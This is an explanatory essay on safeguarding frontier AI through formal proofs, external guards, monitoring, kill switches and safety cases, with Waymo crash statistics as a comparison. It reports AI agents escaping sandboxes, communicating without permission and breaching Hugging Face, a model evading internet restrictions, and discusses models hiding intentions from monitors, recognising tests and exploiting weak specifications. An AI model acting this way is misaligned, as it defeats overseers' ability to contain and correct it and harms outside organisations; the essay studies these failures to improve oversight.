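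ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy grids. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that the gatekeeper could then offer a safer way to use it. Rapid progress disproved the first assumption, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand AI-enabled attacks, starting with cybersecurity.

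By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA turned to other work before anyone had demonstrated a gatekeeper for powerful AI on a large scale, so the proposal's most ambitious claim remains largely untested. This change of direction is not evidence that such a gatekeeper is technically impossible.

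### AI systems that write proofs

ARIA's new plan relies on AI systems that write proofs for a computer to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write each step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

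This could greatly reduce the work needed to prove things about software. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Few organisations have copied this approach because proofs take so much expert labour. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes ARIA's plan to find out whether AI changes that, with teams working in eight-week sprints. Ammann hopes that fleets of AI agents will eventually verify large systems, but she treats how fast this can happen as an open question.

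The verification competition offers some early evidence on how well AI can build formal verification tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a largely AI-written verifier that two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. The result is striking, but it covers only that competition, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

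A machine-checked proof also establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company should also have required the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Dalrymple expects AI systems to find it harder to cheat a kernel than an ordinary set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. But an AI can still exploit a poor specification. Ammann acknowledges that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust in them depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review.

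### Proving the code or proving the model

A proof about code that a model has written covers only the code, not the model. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. A firewall is a program that decides which messages may enter a network. If a model writes the firewall and a kernel checks the proof, the operator knows that the program follows its specification. The operator can rely on that result without knowing the model's dispositions or how capable it is.

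This makes proofs about code unusually valuable when capability is hard to forecast. A proof about the file assistant's checking program, for example, stays correct when a more capable model is introduced, but its assumptions may no longer hold if the new model can exploit a hardware fault.

Proofs about code cover only outputs that have a precise specification. A model can attach a proof to a sorting program, but not to medical advice or a business plan, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice. A model that wrote a firewall and proved it correct might also send the operator a persuasive email recommending different rules. The proof would still be valid for the old rules, but it would not stop the operator from replacing them.

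## Can an unpredictable component be made safe by limits placed around it?

Engineers can often guarantee that a system is safe without proving anything about its most complicated part. They define a region of safe operation, a set of conditions in which the system cannot cause the harm they want to prevent. They add a guard to keep the system inside that region, and a fallback state for it to enter when the guard intervenes. For the file assistant, the region is every state in which files outside the project folder are unchanged, the guard is the checking program, and the fallback is to refuse the command.

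With these limits in place, people don't have to predict what the complicated part will do from moment to moment, but they do have to know whether it could ever get around the limits. For an AI model, that depends on its capability.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version of this method, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to upgrade the software of a running control system without having to trust the new version. The architecture has four parts:

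- An untrusted controller does the work in normal operation. It may be new, very complex or learned from data.
- A monitor measures the state of the system at regular intervals.
- A switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the machinery.
- A backup controller takes over when the rule requires it. It usually performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from any state in a known region.

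Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as a similar design, because its secondary flight controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Suppose an untrusted controller drives a vehicle towards a wall, and the backup can only brake. A vehicle moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If v is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and b is 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres. The backup can prevent a crash if it takes over while the wall is at least 40 metres away.

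The monitor can't wait until the distance is exactly 40 metres, because the untrusted controller might accelerate before the next check. If the checks are T seconds apart and the vehicle's greatest possible acceleration is a, the rule lets the untrusted controller continue only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If a is 3 metres per second squared, the backup has to take over at these distances:

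| Time between checks | Distance from the wall |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 43 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 57 metres |
| 1 second | 74 metres |

A slower monitor needs a larger margin, so the vehicle spends less of its time under the better controller.

If the rule allows the untrusted controller to continue, the backup can still stop the vehicle at the next check. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the vehicle never hits the wall. This guarantee holds whether the controller is a carefully tested program or a random number generator, because the calculation is based on the worst possible command.

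The proof depends on the figures for the brakes and the road. If ice reduces b to 1, the vehicle needs 200 metres to stop, and a backup that takes over at 43 metres will act far too late. The proof also assumes that the untrusted controller can affect the vehicle only by sending commands through the switch. If it could alter the monitor's distance readings, it could cause a crash even with a correct switching rule.

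### Watching a reactor from outside

Nuclear engineers use the same method for reactor cores, which are much harder to model than a vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a reactor's protection system monitors a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, and does not need a detailed model of the core. If a measurement leaves its permitted range, the system shuts the reactor down. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of power also drops the rods and stops the chain reaction.

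This replaces a detailed prediction of the core's behaviour with the simpler claim that the core will not suffer damage while the measurements stay within their limits. Physicists still had to establish that claim. Nobody has found comparable measurements for an AI agent that would reliably show it was about to do harm.

The fallback state may also need protection. At Fukushima Daiichi, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the tsunami cut power to the cooling systems. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend applying the method repeatedly, with further layers of defence in case a guard fails.

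### Operating domains and driverless cars

A driverless car contains learned software that nobody can fully verify, yet several companies run such cars on public roads. They limit each car to an operating domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to run and for which its safety has been argued. The domain might include only certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. It serves the same purpose as the assumption about dry roads in the braking example.

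SAE International classifies a car as Level 4 if it can do all the driving without human supervision, but only in certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself in all conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers.

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service in stages. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It began limited operation in Austin in 2024 and now also operates in Atlanta. A good safety record in Phoenix is only partial evidence that the taxis will be safe in a city with different roads and weather.

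The fallback is usually to stop somewhere safe. A Level 3 car can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself, and the right way to do that depends on the circumstances. In October 2023, another car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

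A simple guard can stop a car from driving into a wall that its sensors detect. But recognising that a child is about to step off the kerb is roughly as hard as driving, so no simple guard can check whether the main software has done it correctly. Much of the confidence in driverless cars therefore comes from their crash records in the conditions they are designed for.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

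| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's totals imply about 3, 80 and 183 crashes of these kinds. The intervals come from applying the Poisson distribution to those counts and treating the human rates as exact. They cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not any mistake in the comparison.

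Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal regulators require and releases its data so others can repeat the analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

A fair comparison requires several adjustments. Police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. It does not correct the other two outcomes in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

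The human figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow, so the results do not extend to motorway driving or snow. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows how Waymo's cars perform against typical driving in these areas, not against a sober, attentive driver.

Independent researchers at IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This was 68% below the human rate, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% by the same Poisson method. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

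The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where they had little data. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

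Small samples can also make self-driving cars look safer in a new city than the evidence justifies. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's cars also had none, the expected number was about ten, so luck is a much less plausible explanation.

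Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. Waymo's total is just short of that. The company's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show the death rate. Even if none of the three crashes in the first row was fatal, the mileage would barely support the claim.

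Before releasing a new software version, Waymo assesses it under its safety framework and makes a safety case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It does not use this crash record to decide whether the version is safe enough, but the record provides a later check on that decision. Because the miles span years of software changes, they are better evidence about Waymo's process for approving versions than about any single version.

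### When external limits work

The method depends on four conditions, which reactors and driverless cars meet much better than a general-purpose AI agent:

| Condition | Reactor | Driverless car | AI agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can specify the safe states | Yes, as limits on a few measurements | Mostly, as avoiding collisions within the domain | Only for some harms, such as changes to a protected file |
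| Checking is easier than doing | Yes | Yes for distances, no for recognising hazards | Yes for a forbidden address, no for a subtle flaw in a program |
| A safe fallback exists | Shutdown, with cooling | Usually a stop | Stopping the model, though its earlier actions may still have effects |
| The component cannot defeat the guard | A core does not look for gaps | Driving software does not look for gaps, but may share faulty sensors with the guard | Doubtful if the model can find security flaws |

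An operator can meet the conditions more fully by giving the agent less freedom. An agent that can only enter text in one form is easy to guard, but it cannot do most of the work that people want agents for. The operator can also have the guard block anything it cannot check, but this will block much of the useful work that people cannot easily check either.

### When the model and the guard fail together

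Suppose a model attempts a harmful action once in every 10,000 actions, and tests show that a guard misses 1% of harmful actions. The chance that an action is harmful and gets through is

P(harmful) × P(missed, given that it is harmful)

If the guard's mistakes have nothing to do with what makes the model misbehave, this is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. But the 1% came from the harmful actions in the tests. If the model's real harmful actions are all of a kind that the guard cannot recognise, the guard misses every one, and the chance is one in 10,000. A mixture of the two gives a figure in between:

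| Share of harmful actions that the guard cannot recognise | Chance that an action is harmful and gets through | Average per day at a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10% | About 1 in 92,000 | 11 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

In the middle row, the guard misses 1% of the harmful actions it can recognise. A blind spot covering only a tenth of the harmful actions makes the result 11 times worse.

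Redundant channels in an aircraft have a similar weakness, but an AI agent, unlike an aircraft part, may search for the conditions in which its backup will fail. Even without a deliberate search, if developers penalise a model during training whenever the guard catches it, the harmful behaviour that remains will tend to be the kind that the guard misses. OpenAI's training guidelines from September address one form of this problem, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide bad intentions from monitors that read its reasoning.

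### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that capable agents can defeat the limits around them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can do and reach. Many of them were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Because OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, it had not turned on all the safeguards it uses for its public products, so safety depended more on the isolation.

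The isolation failed when agents exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI concluded that its models had become powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to work around technical controls when other safeguards were insufficient. Its later review found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The model had therefore become more inclined to behave this way, as well as more capable of it.

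There were warnings before the main intrusion into Hugging Face. The first unauthorised message was sent on 12 May, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access later that month. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, but the people in charge did not understand the wider significance. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and the main intrusion began three days later. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

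The agents also had no good fallback when they could not complete a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score it.

A single incident cannot show how often isolation fails, and this one occurred in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. It still disproves the assumption that the isolation would hold against these models.

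### OpenAI's layered safeguards

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit each model's privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

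The balance between these layers changes as a model moves towards release. During training, when developers know least about the model's disposition, they depend more on sandboxes and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and code. Tight isolation is then impractical, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, other controls in the system and real-time monitoring.

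OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a demanding test, but it covers only the models OpenAI already has. A model in training may become better at finding gaps in the isolation than the models that tested it, so OpenAI still needs some forecast of the new model's capability.

OpenAI had begun to make these changes in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the July incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach its critical level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring adds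 an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind.

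A second incident, on 20 September, was a better test. A model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The guard had detected the problem, but the switch to the fallback state did not work. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

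In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a job needs Control Room's authorisation each time it requests output from a model. Once someone or something orders a job to stop, it can get output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. OpenAI placed the control in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs varies too much and changes too often to be relied on for this.

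This follows the Simplex principle of using a small guard that does not depend on the untrusted part. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often the system has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. Blocking further output does not undo what an agent has already done, such as starting a program on another computer.

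The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to check whether a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. This process could take about an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach. As in the braking example, the margin depends on how much the system can do between checks, and a more capable agent may get from escape to breach in much less than an hour.

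OpenAI's guard also differs from a Simplex monitor in a more basic way, because its reviewers and investigators are AI models themselves. Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Engineers can verify a braking rule because it is a simple comparison of a distance with a limit, but they cannot verify AI models that way. They have to use tests to estimate how often the models fail, and those tests may not include the attacks that a more capable model will find.

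## What can a safety case for a frontier model show?

Tests, proofs and external limits each support only part of what a developer might want to claim about a frontier model. A safety case combines them in one structured argument, so anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the step they doubt.

### From British reactors to AI companies

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, companies mostly showed that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail.

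With a safety case, the company has to argue that its system is safe, and everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. An independent reviewer usually examines the case before a board or regulator decides. Operators of nuclear plants, and of British railways and offshore oil platforms, can't go ahead until a regulator accepts their case.

Buhl and colleagues think this could suit frontier AI, since regulators would not have to keep rewriting rules about methods that companies understand better. But reviewing a safety case would take more judgement than checking compliance with a rule. A weak case might pass, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had been too lenient.

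### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something people can inspect, such as a set of test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the file assistant, the evidence is the clean test sessions, the claim is about ordinary use, and the argument is that the sessions were a random sample of ordinary use and that the log would have recorded any violation.

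Writers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published template for AI safety cases, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence was sufficient.

A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of the safety case. For the file assistant, one defeater is that a script might delete a file after the session ends and logging has stopped. The writers can show that this cannot happen, change the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved.

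The top claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues would not accept "we tested the system with the best available methods" as a top claim, because the system could still be dangerous. For the same reason, a developer that shows it followed its own safety framework (the company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and the response to each) also has to argue that a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

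### Reasons a model might be safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. Buhl and colleagues use three similar ones and leave out the fourth, deference to AI advisers.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence it needs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even if it or a user tried | Tests of dangerous capabilities with strong elicitation, and a forecast of later improvements | A success, or an upgrade beyond what the testers tried |
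| Safeguards | The model may be capable of the harm, but the measures around it would prevent it | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled people and strong models | A way around the safeguards, stolen weights, or a more capable model |
| Trust | The model could cause the harm but will not | Records of its training, tests it cannot recognise, and evidence about its reasoning | Signs of deception, or different behaviour when it recognises a test |
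| Deference | AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe | The advisers' record on questions that people can check | Questions that people can no longer check |

Inability is the simplest argument because it does not depend on the model's disposition. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with it, since it was already implicit in developers' safety frameworks, and to need the other arguments as models became more dangerous. The most capable models have already reached that point in hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could not claim afterwards that they were unable to attack a real company.

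A safeguards argument can assume that the model is trying to cause harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sketched such an argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential data. A red team, acting as a malicious model, tries to get data past the safeguards. The argument depends on the red team bringing out the model's full ability to leak data, on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test, and on a cautious extrapolation from the test results to the whole deployment.

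It is harder to show that a model can be trusted, because the evidence is about how the model is disposed to behave, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Deferring to AI advisers adds another difficulty, because the developer must first show that the advisers are competent and honest.

Developers can combine these arguments. A case might argue that a model cannot design a new disease, that filters stop users from getting help with known ones, and that the model will not sabotage its developer's research.

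### An inability argument from top to bottom

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to offer a small model through an online service. Its top claim is that, for the next 12 months, an unskilled attacker using the model would have less than a 1% chance of shutting down a water company's pumps in any one attempt. The company divides this into five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
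| 1. Every route to the pumps requires the attacker to cross from the office network to the control network | Reports of past attacks, and a workshop with security engineers |
| 2. An unskilled attacker with the model crosses no more often than the model working alone | A trial in which beginners used the model on easier networks |
| 3. The test networks are no harder to cross than real ones | A comparison by engineers from water companies |
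| 4. The model crosses fewer than 1% of the test networks | No crossings in 300 independent tests |
| 5. Nobody will make the model more capable than the tested version within 12 months | A forecast of likely improvements, and tests on a version with extra hacking training |

The argument is that an attacker must make the crossing, succeeds no more often than the model does alone, and faces networks at least as hard as those in the tests. Since the tested version crosses fewer than 1% of the test networks, and the public version will stay weaker than the tested one for a year, the attacker's chance of crossing is below 1%. The figure in the fourth subclaim comes from the rule of three, which gives 3/300, or 1%.

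The fifth subclaim resembles part of an illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

A reviewer now raises three defeaters. The first is that an attacker could avoid hacking by phoning an employee and tricking them into revealing a password. This threatens the first subclaim. The engineers check and find that an employee's password gives access only to the office network, so the attacker would still have to make the crossing. They record the doubt and their answer.

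Another defeater is that the testers may not have found the best way to use the model. The company gives a second team three months to build better scaffolding. The model now completes 45% of the individual steps, up from 30%, but still crosses none of the networks. This result reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because tests give only a lower bound on capability. The company therefore lists it as a remaining doubt for whoever decides whether to release the model.

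The last defeater is that real networks may be easier to cross than the test networks. The reviewer finds that the engineers compared the test networks only with their newest sites. The testers build 100 copies of older sites, some with passwords unchanged since installation, and the model crosses four of them. Its estimated success rate on these sites is 4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 9%.

This defeats the argument. The company could narrow its top claim to modern sites, but it can't prevent attackers from choosing older ones. It can add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, and write a safeguards argument instead. Or it can decide not to release the model.

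Even if the reviewer had found nothing, the tests would have supported only a modest claim. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If attackers made one attempt a year and every success was that deadly, the developer would need 30 million tests without a crossing, by the rule of three. A developer can get near one in ten million only by arguing that serious attempts are very rare, that most successes would do less damage, or that the model completely lacks some necessary ability. Buhl and colleagues offer their example as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be sound.

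### How confidence is lost between the evidence and the top claim

The company's argument needs all five subclaims to be true. If it is 95% confident in each, the doubts add up to at most 25%, so

P(all five true) ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

This lower limit holds however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95%, but only if all five subclaims would be false in exactly the same circumstances. The more subclaims a case has, the more confidence it loses:

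| Subclaims, each held at 95% | Guaranteed confidence in all of them | Confidence if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, the company would need 99% confidence in each of its five subclaims. With 20 subclaims, it would need 99.75% confidence in each. Merging them into fewer, broader subclaims would not help, since a broader subclaim has more ways to be wrong.

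If a subclaim is false, the case no longer gives a good reason to believe the top claim, but the top claim may still be true. A confidence of 75% therefore does not mean a 25% chance of an attack. The percentages also have different bases, since a statistician can calculate a limit for the fourth subclaim, while a figure for the first reflects how much the engineers trust their own list of routes.

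The company can regain some confidence by supporting the top claim with a second argument. If it also has a safeguards argument that it trusts at 75%, and the two arguments would fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.25², or about 94%. The true figure would be lower, because a single theft could defeat both arguments. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and keep improving the model for longer than the forecast allowed. Without knowing how the failures are related, the company can still justify only 75% confidence.

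### What developers and governments have produced

Much of the published work consists of templates and sketches for hypothetical systems. AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers built on the categories of Clymer and colleagues, and helped write both a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks and the sketch about an agent leaking data. A developer using such a template still has to supply the evidence.

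Companies have also put the idea of a safety case into their policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" at one capability level. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, came closer to a safety case for a real model. It argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. When an argument is written down, a reviewer who accepts its conclusion can still show where the support is weak.

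System cards, which developers publish with new models, usually contain more test results but less argument than safety cases. A card may report dozens of evaluations without explaining why they are enough to justify release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 did disclose one gap, the lack of a formal alignment assessment from Apollo Research.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

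The guidelines cover technical safeguards, the management of training runs and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends that both people and AI agents check training data for tasks that reward cheating. It also recommends that developers measure how often a model recognises a test, set limits at which they will stop, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

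According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The quality of the safety case would count in the performance reviews of those responsible for the run. Developers should also be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models, because its influence could remain in later models after they stop using it.

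thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One concern is that a list of known precautions may omit the one that turns out to matter. The blogger would also count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it.

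By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine the alignment and safeguards of its models. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relates, Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

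- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these claims would form much of a trust argument, but it would have obvious defeaters. The models may recognise the tests, and the trend Pachocki describes towards less written reasoning makes the last claim harder to establish. The claim about internal use also provides little evidence about a future version with wider access.

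Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Does the case start too late?

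Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where researchers also developed the BIG argument, think the AI field uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. In most AI proposals, the case instead addresses whether a finished model is safe to release.

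Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. A comparable safety case for a frontier model would explain why the developer chose particular training data, whether it removed material that could help someone make a weapon, and whether it considered a safer architecture before training began.

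They also question the reasons for adopting safety cases. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both point to other industries that use them. If AI developers leave out most of what engineers in those industries do, those industries' record is no longer a good reason to expect the method to work for AI.

Part of this criticism applies less now than when they wrote it. OpenAI's September guidelines cover one stage of training, reinforcement learning, and its November process requires a review at each stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. In the July incident, for example, the agents escaped during a test of their abilities, long before anybody would have written a safety case for releasing the model.

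An AI developer can also imitate an engine maker only up to a point. An engineer who makes a fan blade thicker can calculate how much stronger it will be, but a developer who removes a tenth of the chemistry papers from the training data usually has to train the model and test it to learn what changed. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that an AI safety case must be able to grow as developers discover what a model can do. The early part of such a case would therefore record reasonable precautions but could not show how much they had achieved.

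Feakins and colleagues accept that the testing methods in AI safety cases are rigorous and could be an important part of a fuller safety case. They want developers to connect those methods to a risk assessment that starts before training.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the fire, but it did not identify the serious danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot air duct. An official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

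In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of views on the subject, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warns that asking researchers at AI companies to write a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects", because they would start from the position that the model is safe and look for ways to argue it. He would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They say a good one should be a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes the method's purpose, but the Nimrod safety case shows that even experienced engineers can fail to use it that way. An AI company that has spent months and a lot of money on a model has at least as strong a reason to want a favourable conclusion as those engineers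 had.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. OpenAI's guidelines include a milder measure, the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain how it happened.

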